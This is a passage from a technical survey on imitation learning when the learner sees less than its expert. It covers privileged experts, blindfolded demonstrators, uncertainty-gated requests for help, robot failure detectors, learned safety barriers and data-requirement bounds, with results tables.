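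They also tested a task in which a robot finger has to find the larger of two bumps and stay there. The expert goes straight to it. When they added a penalty of 100 for settling on the larger bump without first checking the smaller one, ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses no expert, did better than COSIL, and the ADVISOR variant failed to learn. The expert had not been changed to account for the penalty, so it still demonstrated the penalized behavior.

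### An independent comparison

Mammadov and colleagues compared COSIL and student-informed training with their own method, RAIL. RAIL removes private information automatically by training two encoders, one for the expert's observation and one for the learner's observation of the same state, to produce matching vectors. The policy learns from the expert's vectors and then runs on the learner's. Rewards train the policy but not the encoders.

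The table gives the learner's success rate, except in the last row, which gives its return. In Corners, the goal is in one of four corners and only the expert knows which. TunnelVision is the grid where the learner sees three cells. The last two tasks use camera images.

| Task | DAgger | COSIL | Student-informed | RAIL | Reinforcement learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
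| TunnelVision | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CollectHealth | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| QuarterCheetah | −484 | −308 | 721 | 2510 | 1824 |

When the researchers gave the learners the same information as the expert, all the imitation methods performed almost as well as the expert, so the missing information explains most of the failures. Student-informed training helped on two tasks but also made the expert worse. On QuarterCheetah, the expert's return fell from 2187 to 963. COSIL's results may be partly due to its settings, because the researchers used one fixed target for the difference between expert and learner, while COSIL's inventors searched for a good target for each task.

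RAIL did best, but it beat plain reinforcement learning only in the image tasks. Blocking the reward from the encoders was essential. Without it, the expert still solved Corners every time, but the learner's success rate fell to 0.28 because the encoders had learned to pass on private information. With the block, a separate network could guess the goal corner from the expert's vector only 25.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

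### A driver that uses only what the learner can sense

LEAD, a project on simulated driving, removes information by hand. Its expert is a set of rules, so gradient-based training can't adjust it. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, worked in the simulator CARLA, where a program with access to the exact state of the traffic drives the car and a network learns to copy it from cameras and laser scans. They identified three differences between the two:

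| Difference | Original set-up | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | The expert reacts to road users and traffic lights that the cameras can't see, and knows every speed limit. | It ignores people, vehicles and lights outside the camera view, allowing for weather and darkness. It drives no faster than the limit or the nearby traffic, whichever is lower. |
| Uncertainty | The expert brakes only when exact speeds and positions predict a collision. | It also brakes near visible hazards, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves extra room for oncoming vehicles when turning across their path. |
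| Intent | The expert follows a detailed route, while the learner gets one target point. | The learner gets the previous, current and next target points, and its network uses them earlier. |

The first two rows change the expert. The third gives the learner more information and leaves the expert alone.

The researchers then trained the same network architecture separately on equal amounts of data from the old and new experts. The main measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 m. Each learner's score is an average over three trained networks.

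| Learner | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Trained on the changed expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Also with target points used earlier in the network | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also with three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

Changing the expert raised the learner's score on the long routes by half. The expert's own score stayed at 73 on these routes and fell from 97.0 to 96.8 on the short ones, so a higher-scoring expert doesn't explain the improvement. But the new expert finished 96.6% of the short routes without an infraction, compared with 92.3% for the old one, and completed 93% of the long routes' distance, while the old one completed all of it. Some of the learner's improvement may therefore come from copying a more cautious driver. Nguyen and colleagues changed visibility and uncertainty together, so the scores don't show which mattered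 more.

They also counted infractions per 100 km, a more direct measure of safety. The categories were collisions with pedestrians, vehicles and fixed objects, leaving the lane, running red lights, ignoring stop signs, straying from the route and getting stuck. Infractions generally became less frequent both after the expert changed and after the learner received better route information, but route deviations increased after the changes to the route information.

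That increase occurred because the new network relies less on its target point. The old network steered hard towards the target point, which brought the car back when it had strayed but also made it swerve into the next lane while ignoring the traffic there. The new network commits fewer infractions overall but is less able to return to the route after straying. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using DAgger or reinforcement learning to restore this ability, since the expert's recordings contain no recoveries from off-route positions.

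A larger version of the learner, trained on more data and with radar added, scored 62 on the long routes. In a town absent from its training data, on routes averaging 12 km, it scored only 3.5, compared with 1.1 for the earlier model and 36.3 for the original expert. It committed fewer infractions per kilometre than the earlier model but completed less of the route, 40% compared with 50%.

### Covering a demonstrator's eyes

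Engineers can't adjust a human expert by gradient descent, but they can control what the expert sees. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid part of the task from human demonstrators while recording the complete observations for the learner. The learner therefore has more information than its expert, the reverse of the usual problem. When the expert acts only on things the learner can also see, the cause of latching is absent.

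The purpose here is to help the learner with new tasks. A person who sees a whole maze walks straight to the goal, and a network can memorise that route. A person who sees only the nearby corridors has to search, and the same way of searching may work in other mazes. Zisselman and colleagues support this idea with a bound on how far the clone falls short of the best policy for each task, averaged over tasks. Leaving out constants, it is

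R · H · (e_expert + e_fit + √(I · A · ln(A/δ) / m) + ln(N · m/δ) / n)

R is the largest total reward, H the number of steps, A the number of possible actions and N the number of policies the learner can choose from. There are m tasks with n demonstrations each, and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. In the third term, I measures how much information the demonstrator's internal representation contains about which task it is. Reducing I to a quarter of its value halves this term, as would demonstrating four times as many tasks (apart from a logarithm elsewhere in the bound).

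The term e_expert measures how often the blindfolded demonstrator's choices differ from those of a fully informed optimal policy. The researchers argue that it can be zero when only eventual success earns a reward, because a slow search that succeeds then earns as much as a direct route. The theorem assumes a deterministic expert and a finite set of actions, so it doesn't strictly cover a robot arm.

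The first experiments used two video games, one in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze and another in which the player must also collect keys and open locks. People recorded about 4,000 successful games on 200 levels for each kind of demonstrator. The researchers then trained recurrent networks to imitate each kind, using 10 random seeds. Both kinds of clone did similarly well on the training levels. On new levels, the clone of blindfolded players kept improving during training, while the clone of the other players got slightly worse.

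Blindfolded players took longer, 52 steps per maze instead of 29, so their recordings also contained more data. The researchers checked whether this explained the result in a smaller maze experiment with 100 levels:

| Demonstrations | Number of games | Total steps | Score on new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full view | 2,000 | 57,166 | 3.35 |
| Full view, more games | 4,608 | 115,290 | 3.65 |
| Blindfolded | 2,000 | 103,238 | 6.37 |

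Doubling the ordinary data barely helped. What the blindfolded players did mattered much more than how long they did it.

The researchers then taught a real robot arm to insert pegs of different shapes into matching holes. Demonstrators controlled the arm while watching its wrist cameras, and recorded 400 insertions for each training shape. For the blindfolded group, software covered the hole in the image, so they had to turn the peg and feel for the right angle. In the main tests, with 24 attempts per shape, clones of the blindfolded demonstrators did better on all ten shapes, and their advantage was larger when training included fewer shapes.

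Another experiment used two training shapes, a square and a star, and compared the mask with random noise of different strengths:

| What obscured the demonstrator's view | Demonstrators' success | Robot, square | Robot, star | Robot, plus (new) | Robot, ellipse (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 71% | 67% | 20% | 17% |
| Moderate noise | 96% | 100% | 88% | 96% | 79% |
| Strong noise | 95% | 92% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
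| Very strong noise | 58% | 46% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Mask over the hole | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 96% |

The robot also improved on the familiar shapes. It had learned to recover from a slightly inaccurate first attempt by searching. However, the success rates don't measure how hard the robot pressed on the board while searching.

### What a limited expert can't show

Searching works well for inserting a peg because a wrong attempt does little damage, but a driver who doesn't hear the forecast may discover ice on the road by skidding. Blindfolding a demonstrator on a real machine moves some of the danger from the learner's first trips to the demonstrations. Blindfolded demonstrators were also slower, needing between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many steps to insert the training pegs.

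A2D, guided policy optimisation and student-informed training need a simulator, which avoids the physical danger, or another setting where failures have minor consequences. They also need a reward and an expert that training can adjust. A2D's expert must be differentiable, which rules out the driving program in LEAD and any human. COSIL accepts a fixed expert but needs an action from it in every state the learner visits during training. LEAD needs neither a differentiable expert nor a new learning algorithm, but engineers had to work out each rule for driving in the dark or turning across traffic. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work with human drivers or on real roads.

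Hiding information from an expert doesn't automatically make it cautious either. An expert that can't see behind a parked van may drive past it at full speed. LEAD's expert slows down in poor visibility because someone wrote a rule telling it to, and the blindfolded players searched because they knew they were missing information.

An engineer can also hide too much from the expert. Very strong noise made the peg demonstrators fail 42% of the time, and the robot then did worse on the training shapes than with no blindfold. A less obvious mistake is to hide everything missing from the learner's current observation, even if the learner saw it earlier. Suppose a child walks behind the van and disappears from the camera. A filter that removes everything outside the current image also removes the child, so the expert doesn't slow down. A learner with memory could have known that the child was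 there, but the demonstrations would teach it not to slow down either.

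## Can the policy tell when it does not know enough to act?

A changed expert can teach caution only in the kinds of situations that training covers. Elsewhere, the learner needs some signal that it lacks information, so that it can slow down, look again or ask for help. Several things can be uncertain, and a signal that responds to one may not respond to the others.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

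The tiger problem provides an example of each kind:

| Uncertainty about | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| the latent state | which door hides the tiger | listening again |
| the learned model | whether a growl is right 85% or 65% of the time | more training data |
| the expert | whether the expert would open a door after two growls | more demonstrations, or asking |

These uncertainties can occur separately. After one growl, the learner has a 15% chance of being wrong about where the tiger is, but an expert with the same hearing always listens again then, so the action to copy is clear. An expert who passes a pillar on the left half the time and on the right half the time is hard to predict, but a learner that can see the pillar has no reason to ask for help.

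A belief state represents only uncertainty about the latent state, and it is computed as if the model were correct. Suppose an agent assumes that its hearing is 85% accurate when the true figure is 65%. After two growls from the left, it puts the probability that the tiger is on the left at 97%, but the correct figure is 78%.

A single learned vector may express none of the three. A running difference of two growls can mean a probability of 97% or 78%, depending on how accurate the hearing is, and the difference doesn't include that accuracy. Imitation trains the vector to help reproduce the expert's action, not to record the probability that the action is wrong. The network still outputs a vector of the usual form when a history is unlike anything in the training data.

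Engineers often estimate model uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. But they can also agree when the latent state is unclear. In the tiger problem, ten policies cloned from an expert who can see through the doors would agree perfectly, since each would learn to open each door half the time.

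### Hidden cars

In *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?*, Haklidir (2026) ran into a similar problem in a driving experiment. The experiment used Highway-Env, a simple motorway simulator, and gave the learner noisy readings of the four nearest vehicles. At every step, each vehicle had a 10% (mild), 25% (moderate) or 50% (severe) chance of disappearing from those readings. The learner trained on rewards, plus a term with weight λ that pulled its actions towards those of a privileged expert.

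The aim was to give the learner more guidance when it was uncertain. Five networks predicted the next observation, and their disagreement determined λ, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.5. In the severe case, λ fell almost to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 training steps, although half the vehicles were still hidden at any moment.

Haklidir calls this observability blindness. The simulator sets a hidden vehicle's readings to zero in both the input and the prediction target, so training never tests a prediction of where a vehicle is while it is hidden. The networks can therefore agree about everything visible and give no warning about hidden vehicles. However, λ collapsed even sooner in the mild and moderate cases, after about 1,500 steps, so the collapse alone does not show that hidden vehicles caused it. The ensemble's design supports that explanation better than the comparison between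 levels does.

A much simpler rule did best in the severe case. It ignored uncertainty and lowered λ steadily from 0.5 to 0.01.

| Guidance in the severe case | Average return | Worst of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 75.2 | 61.7 |
| Set by the ensemble | 89.2 | 72.5 |
| Constant, λ = 0.01 | 96.2 | 55.6 |
| Constant, λ = 0.1 | 105.6 | 74.7 |
| Steady linear decrease | 116.5 | 103.3 |

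Each method had only three runs, and the results were noisy. When Haklidir repeated one of the ensemble runs with the same random seed, the return was 134.0 instead of 98.8, a larger gap than that between the ensemble and the linear schedule. In the milder cases, most methods had a single run. The return also combines speed and lane-keeping with collisions. Haklidir reports collision rates only for the constant weight of 0.01, where they rose from 17.8% in the mild case to 26.7% in the severe one.

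Haklidir proposed training the ensemble to predict the full state, including hidden vehicles, but did not test this. It may not be enough, because predicting the average again minimises squared error. With enough data, the networks would agree on a hidden vehicle's average position, however uncertain that position was. Networks that predict a distribution over positions would preserve the uncertainty.

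### When to hand over control

Uncertainty can also be used to choose whether the expert or the learner acts. Ordinary DAgger chooses between them at random early in training, so the learner may be in control when it is about to crash. Gated versions use a rule instead. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* introduced one of the first, SafeDAgger, in 2016. A separate safety policy predicts when the learner is likely to depart from the expert's action and hands control to the expert, without querying the expert at every step.

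The same error can be harmless on an open road and disastrous beside a wall, so a fixed limit on the difference between learner and expert is too strict in one place and too lax in the other. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, therefore added a second test. Their learner acts only if

‖ā − a_E‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

where ā is the average action of an ensemble, a_E is the expert's action, σ² is the variance of the ensemble's actions, and τ and χ are limits that the engineer chooses. The variance stands in for closeness to danger. Menda and colleagues reason that experts keep away from danger, so a state unlike those in the demonstrations is more likely to be near it.

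This reasoning fails when danger looks familiar. A robot feeding someone brings a spoon close to the person's mouth in every demonstration, but the movement still allows little error. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, added a measure of risk, 1 − Q, where Q estimates the discounted probability that the learner will complete the task from its current state. The robot asks for help if either its ensemble variance or its risk is too high. They tested the combination on a simulated task in which a robot threads a ring over a peg:

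| Who or what decides when to get help | Success alone after training | Success with help available |
|---|---|---|
| Variance and risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Variance only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| A person watching all the time | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

With risk alone, the robot failed in 8 of 20 attempts even though help was available. In a user study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods, and interrupted the person less often.

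The person sets a budget for these interruptions, which determines the thresholds. With a budget of 1%, the robot asks for help when its variance or its risk is in the top 1% of values seen so far. This limits the burden on the person, but it ties the number of requests to the person's availability, so a 1% budget can't cover every case if 5% of situations need help.

An ensemble's variance can miss a hazard or trigger an unnecessary request for help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example of each in simulated driving. When the car in front turned suddenly, the variance stayed below its threshold, although the expert judged that help was needed. Later, the variance triggered a request on a curve that the improved learner could already handle. The paper's method, AIM, trains a network to predict where the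 learner's action will differ from the expert's. With 2,000 steps of expert help, the AIM learner succeeded in 82% of test drives, close to the expert's 84%. EnsembleDAgger reached 60% and ThriftyDAgger 58%. The experts in these tests were trained networks, which don't get tired or make a person's mistakes.

Predicting disagreement should also work better than ensemble variance when the expert sees more than the learner. A learner that picks a door at random will disagree half the time with an expert who can see the tiger, however much data the learner has. An accurate predictor would keep predicting this disagreement, while the variance of an ensemble would fall to zero. The AIM experiments do not isolate this case.

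### Detecting failure in newer robots

Many newer robots run vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers have built detectors that raise an alarm when one of these models, or a smaller diffusion policy, seems about to fail.

Failures are varied and hard to collect, so Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained detectors on successful runs alone. Their best score comes from a network that maps familiar observations to random noise from a bell curve, so an observation that lands far from the centre is unusual. They then use conformal prediction to set an alarm threshold for each moment of the task, based on past scores. A new successful run has at most a chosen probability, such as 5%, of crossing the threshold at any point.

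This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, and it holds only if new runs resemble the ones that set the threshold. When Xu and colleagues took the best score for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes left alone. Suppose both shares are 76% and 10 of 100 runs fail. The detector then misses about 2 of the 10 failures and interrupts about 22 of the 90 successes, so about three out of four alarms are false.

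Unfamiliar conditions made false alarms much more common. When real robots started from changed conditions, such as a crumpled towel, thresholds set from ordinary runs sometimes flagged nearly every attempt, including successful ones. The scores also use only the two most recent observations, so a robot that has lost count of the lemons it put into a bowl gets the same score as if it had counted correctly.

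*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov et al., 2026) detects failures by combining two signals that need no examples of failure. The first is the distance between the policy's internal features and those it produces on its training data, and the second is the mismatch between each newly planned sequence of movements and the previous plan. The results depended heavily on the policy. On a task with cups, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.93 for one policy and 0.63 for another. Neither signal will rise if something important is hidden but the scene looks familiar and the robot moves smoothly.

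A failure detector can also score worse than an alarm that sounds on every run. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on real robots with new objects, clutter and changed lighting, using the F1 score, which combines the share of failures detected with the share of alarms that are correct. For one policy, a standard detector scored 0.41, while a constant alarm would have scored 0.73. Training and calibrating the detector on altered scenes and instructions raised its score only to 0.54. For a second policy, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, just above the constant alarm's 0.77.

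### Is the alarm worth acting on?

A correct alarm doesn't help if it comes too late for the robot to recover. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the full state of a simulated robot every few steps and ran 128,340 continuations from those points. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 contained a saved moment from which the policy had at least an even chance of succeeding if it carried on. When the robot could also stop, back away and try again, the number rose to 34. In the other 32, neither response gave it those odds at any saved moment. In some other conditions, the scripted retreat reduced the chance of recovery.

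The researchers also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm ends the attempt and starts a new one. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

f* = p / (1 − p) × d × (saving per detected failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

where p is the share of attempts that fail and d is the share of failures detected. Suppose 10% of attempts fail, the detector catches them all, and a false alarm costs five times as much as an early stop saves. Then f* is 2.2%. In the main experiments, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately could afford a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. One real monitor, tuned to a rate of 5%, did worse than never intervening.

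This calculation includes only time and resets, because every failure in the tests was a robot running out of time. If stopping a failure also prevented physical harm as bad as 20 false alarms, f* in the example above would exceed 100%, and any number of false alarms would be worth accepting.

### Asking when plausible experts disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) uses Bayesian inference to derive a rule for when the imitator should ask the demonstrator for help. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action, then rescales the weights. The imitator's own actions leave the weights unchanged, so they do not count as evidence about the demonstrator.

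At each step, the imitator considers only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose two leading models of the demonstrator remain. One predicts braking with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.5, and both predict driving on otherwise. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, drives on with probability 0.3 and asks with probability 0.2. If one model predicts that the demonstrator always brakes and the other that it never does, the imitator always asks. If both predict braking half the time, the imitator never asks, because the predictions match even though the demonstrator's choice is random. The rule therefore responds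 to uncertainty about which model is right, not to randomness in the demonstrator's behaviour.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t and A is the number of possible actions, then

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, requests become rarer over time. Another theorem shows that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator is in control remain unlikely when the imitator is in control. These results don't require the environment to reset, so they cover irreversible mistakes, which the DAgger guarantees do not.

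The bounds are far too loose to certify a real system. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the limit on the sum is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Even over a single step, the bound on a bad event falls below 1 only if its probability under the demonstrator is less than about 1 in 10⁷³⁰⁰⁰.

The imitator did much better than this in a toy example, where it learned to choose restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs, it queried the demonstrator about 487 times in 32,768 steps, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

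The theorems assume that the true demonstrator is on the list and that someone can estimate its prior weight well enough to choose α. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator asks. Computation is another obstacle because the imitator needs a weight for every model. This is manageable in the restaurant example because each model consists of 12 separate settings. For a list of all programs that run in linear time, it is possible in principle but not practical.

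The theorem about unlikely events requires an action to have the same effects whoever chooses it, and this is the most important assumption for partial observability. A privileged expert violates it. In the tiger problem, the all-seeing expert always opens the door with the reward, while the imitator does so only half the time. Over many rounds, the expert's record fits the model "opens each door half the time", so an imitator with that model among its candidate models would gradually stop asking the expert and choose at random.

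### Learning a safety barrier from demonstrations

Asking for help works only if someone can answer in time. Another safeguard restricts what the agent may do. A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. In a simple version, every step must satisfy

h(s′) − h(s) ≥ −κ h(s)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.2, an agent at h = 1 may move to a state with h = 0.8, but an agent at h = 0.1 may go no lower than 0.08. It has to approach the boundary more and more slowly. If h is already negative, the next step must raise it. A function counts as a valid barrier only if some available action always meets the condition.

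Engineers usually design the barrier function h by hand. Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, learn it during adversarial imitation. Their discriminator computes h(s′) − h(s) + κh(s), and training makes this high for the expert's steps and low for the learner's. An extra loss pushes h above zero in states the expert visited and below zero in states the learner visited. The method needs no recorded actions, and it needs no safety labels because it treats all expert data as safe and all learner data as unsafe. A safe route that the expert never took therefore counts as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that narrow demonstrations can make the barrier too cautious.

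They trained the method in simulation and tested it on a small real car with four obstacle layouts:

| Method | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Planning-based imitation | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Planning-based imitation with barrier | 13 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These are direct measurements of harmful events, and the improvement is large. But zero collisions in 20 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The GAIL car with a barrier avoided obstacles but almost never reached its goal. The learned barrier influences the policy or planner through a reward, so it is not a hard limit. Collisions continued to accumulate during training in simulation.

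### A constraint on an estimated state

The "state" s in Vishwakarma and colleagues' formulation is what the agent infers from its observations. The barrier condition can hold for that inferred state even when the car is about to hit something its sensors missed. The filter that let the wax overheat failed for a similar reason.

An agent with a belief state could apply the constraint to the whole distribution, but it matters how. In the tiger problem, let h be +1 if opening the right-hand door is safe and −1 if the tiger is behind it. If the average of h has to be positive, the agent may open the door as soon as it is 51% sure that the tiger is on the left. If h has to be positive in every state with non-zero probability, the agent can never open a door. A third option is to limit the total probability of the unsafe states:

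Σ b(s) over all s with h(s) < 0 ≤ δ

With δ = 1%, the agent has to wait until one side leads by three growls, when the risk is 0.5%.

This limit is only as reliable as the belief b. After three failed pulls in the five-armed bandit, the latching learner would satisfy a 1% limit on the risk of choosing a wrong arm, even though its actual risk would be 98%.

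## How much data does imitation under partial observability need?

A reliable belief takes data to learn, and "data" can mean several things:

- **demonstrations**, such as the 50 recordings that BMIL used
- **distinct tasks**, which the bound for blindfolded experts counts separately from the demonstrations of each task
- **expert queries**, such as the labels that DAgger requests for situations the learner has reached
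- **environment steps**, of which BMIL needed 10 million
- **access to the true state** during training, which usually requires a simulator

A method that needs less of one kind of data often needs more of another. BMIL, for example, needs few demonstrations but a great deal of practice. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) proves separate lower bounds on the amount of demonstrations and practice needed. Both bounds grow as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss of reward. Only the bound on practice depends on how many models of the environment the learner must choose between, and it falls as the number of demonstrations rises. Both bounds assume that the learner sees the full state.

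### Eleven beliefs instead of 1,024 histories

Suppose an expert in the tiger problem always listens ten times and then opens the door that is more likely to be safe. The growls can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, but the belief depends only on how many of the ten came from the left, so it has 11 possible values.

This makes a large difference to a learner that can only look up cases it has seen. After 100 demonstrations, a new episode has a 44% chance of containing a sequence of growls absent from the recordings, but only a 0.9% chance of leading to a belief absent from them.

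But the learner usually has to learn from the expert's recordings which histories lead to the same belief. An expert who opens a door as soon as one side leads by two growls never produces a lead of three, so its recordings contain no evidence about what a lead of three means. If an engineer later makes the learner wait for more certainty, the learner has to extrapolate. The robot that lost count of its button presses shows how badly an encoder can do on histories the expert never produced.

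### Cloning an expert the learner can represent

The older T²ε bound suggests that cloning gets much harder as episodes get longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this need not happen. They assume that the learner sees the full state, that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and that the total reward lies between 0 and R. The learner chooses from N candidate policies, one of which is the expert's. With probability at least 1 − δ, cloning from n demonstrations with the usual −ln π(a | s) loss then gives

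J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where J is expected total reward. The length of the episode does not appear.

The proof is based on whole episodes instead of separate steps. Minimising the loss selects the policy that gives the recorded episodes the highest probability, so the learner estimates the expert's distribution over entire episodes. Two policies follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever is in control, and a disagreement can lose at most R. The older analysis multiplied the average error per step by the length of the episode to allow for distribution shift.

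This bound can also limit harm directly. Cloning never uses the reward, so the bound holds for every reward function in the allowed range. If an engineer sets the reward to 1 for an episode without a collision and 0 otherwise, the bound limits how much more often the learner collides than the expert. With a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, about 14,000 demonstrations keep the learner's collision rate at most 1 percentage point above the expert's, and about 140,000 keep it at most 0.1 points above.

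If the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, R equals the episode length H, so the bound grows with H. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can beat a constant times H/n in all such problems, even if the learner can query the expert, knows the dynamics and can recover from mistakes. DAgger can still help a learner that has a separate policy for each time step, but most networks use the same weights throughout an episode. In tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the cloned policy's loss did not grow with episode length once the researchers put the rewards on a common scale.

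An expert that acts at random is harder to clone. The main term in the bound becomes proportional to √(σ² ln(N/δ) / n), where σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its reward. Halving the loss then takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

The theorem also covers partially observable problems if the learner and the expert have the same observations, because the history can then replace the state. For the expert who listens ten times, the table gives the number of demonstrations the bound requires for a loss of at most 1% of the reward range, with 95% confidence.

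| What the learner has to learn | ln N | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| A door for each of the 1,024 histories | 710 | 571,000 |
| A door for each of the 11 beliefs, when someone supplies the belief | 7.6 | 9,100 |
| Any grouping of the histories into 11 classes, and a door for each class | 710 | 571,000 |
| An update rule for a memory with 21 states, and a door for each state | at most 142 | 117,000 |

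Letting a learner group histories in any way saves no data, because it can still represent every possible policy. The learner in the last row needs less data because it uses the same update rule after every growl. Its 21 memory states cover every lead from ten on the left to ten on the right, so it has 42 transitions to learn (21 states times two possible growls).

All four numbers are far higher than a sensible learning method would need. They also rest on the assumption that training finds the best candidate, which it often failed to do in the long-delay memory tests of Li and colleagues.

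### When no available policy matches the expert

The guarantee no longer holds if the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study this case and name partial observability and privileged information among its causes. They look for guarantees of the form

D²(learner, expert) ≤ C · D²(best available policy, expert) + a term that shrinks with more data

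D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions over whole episodes. D² is 0 when the distributions are the same and 2 when they have no episode in common.

With ordinary cloning, C can grow in proportion to the episode length H, or be infinite if some candidate policies give almost no probability to actions the expert takes. The upper bound on lost reward grows with D, and so with √C. If the best available policy is at a distance of 0.01 and episodes have 100 steps, the cloned policy could be at a distance of about 0.1, ignoring constants.

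Rohatgi and colleagues reduce C to roughly H by combining two changes. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and choose between them with a more robust test. They also mix the expert's action probabilities into the loss, if these are available. In general, no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can do better. This limit also applies to some methods that query the expert interactively.

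Another method compares the probabilities that pairs of policies give to whole episodes. It keeps C constant but takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid substantial growth in C for one simple class of models.

The general barrier may matter less in practice than it seems. In the example that proves it, the best available policy has a D² of only 2⁻ᴴ, so multiplying by H still leaves a negligible error. In a separate example, ordinary cloning starts with a larger error, which grows with the horizon. The horizon experiment of Song and colleagues fits that pattern. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) also gives a bound that grows as T², for recordings affected by hidden variables, some of which the expert sees. The bound reduces to T²ε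 when there are no hidden variables.

A more basic problem is that the policy closest to the expert's may be a bad one. In the tiger problem, the expert sees through the doors, and a learner that can't will match it most closely by opening one at random, which gives a D² of 0.59. A learner that listens first gathers information before an irreversible act, but its D² is 2, the maximum, because the expert never listens, and more data will not change that.

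### What access to the true state saves

Other researchers study how much data an agent needs to find a good policy through reinforcement learning. In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) study L-step decodable problems, in which the last L observations and the actions between them determine the latent state exactly. For example, a car's last two camera frames might determine its position and velocity.

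An agent can treat each possible window as one large state. With O observations and A actions, there are up to Oᴸ · Aᴸ⁻¹ windows, and a standard algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to

Oᴸ · Aᴸ · poly(H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

where poly(H) is a polynomial in the episode length. Efroni and colleagues also give an algorithm for camera images and other rich observations whose data requirement does not depend on O. It still depends on Aᴸ, and they prove that some problems require at least a constant times Aᴸ/ε² samples. With four actions and ε = 0.1, Aᴸ/ε² is about 100,000 for L = 5 and about 100 million for L = 10.

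For example, if a combination lock gives no reward until an agent has entered L correct digits in a row, the agent may have to try most of the combinations. An expert who demonstrates the combination removes the need to search. The lower bound therefore applies to an agent that has to discover good behaviour, and an imitator may need much less data.

Access to the true state during training removes the dependence on L. Cai and colleagues assume that the previous state, the last action and the new observation together determine the new state. This condition covers every L-step decodable problem. Their method has two parts:

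1. Train an expert that sees the state.
2. Run the expert in the simulator and record the previous state, action, observation and new state at each step. From these records, learn a function that gives the new state.

When it acts, the learner applies this function to its own previous estimate of the state and takes the expert's action for the new estimate. If the chance of any wrong estimate in an episode is at most ε, the learner loses at most Hε compared with the expert. The number of episodes and the computing time are both polynomial in H, A, O, the number of states S, 1/ε and ln(1/δ). The simulator's labels break one long history into many single-step problems, so the learner needs a table with S · A · O entries instead of one with an entry for every window.

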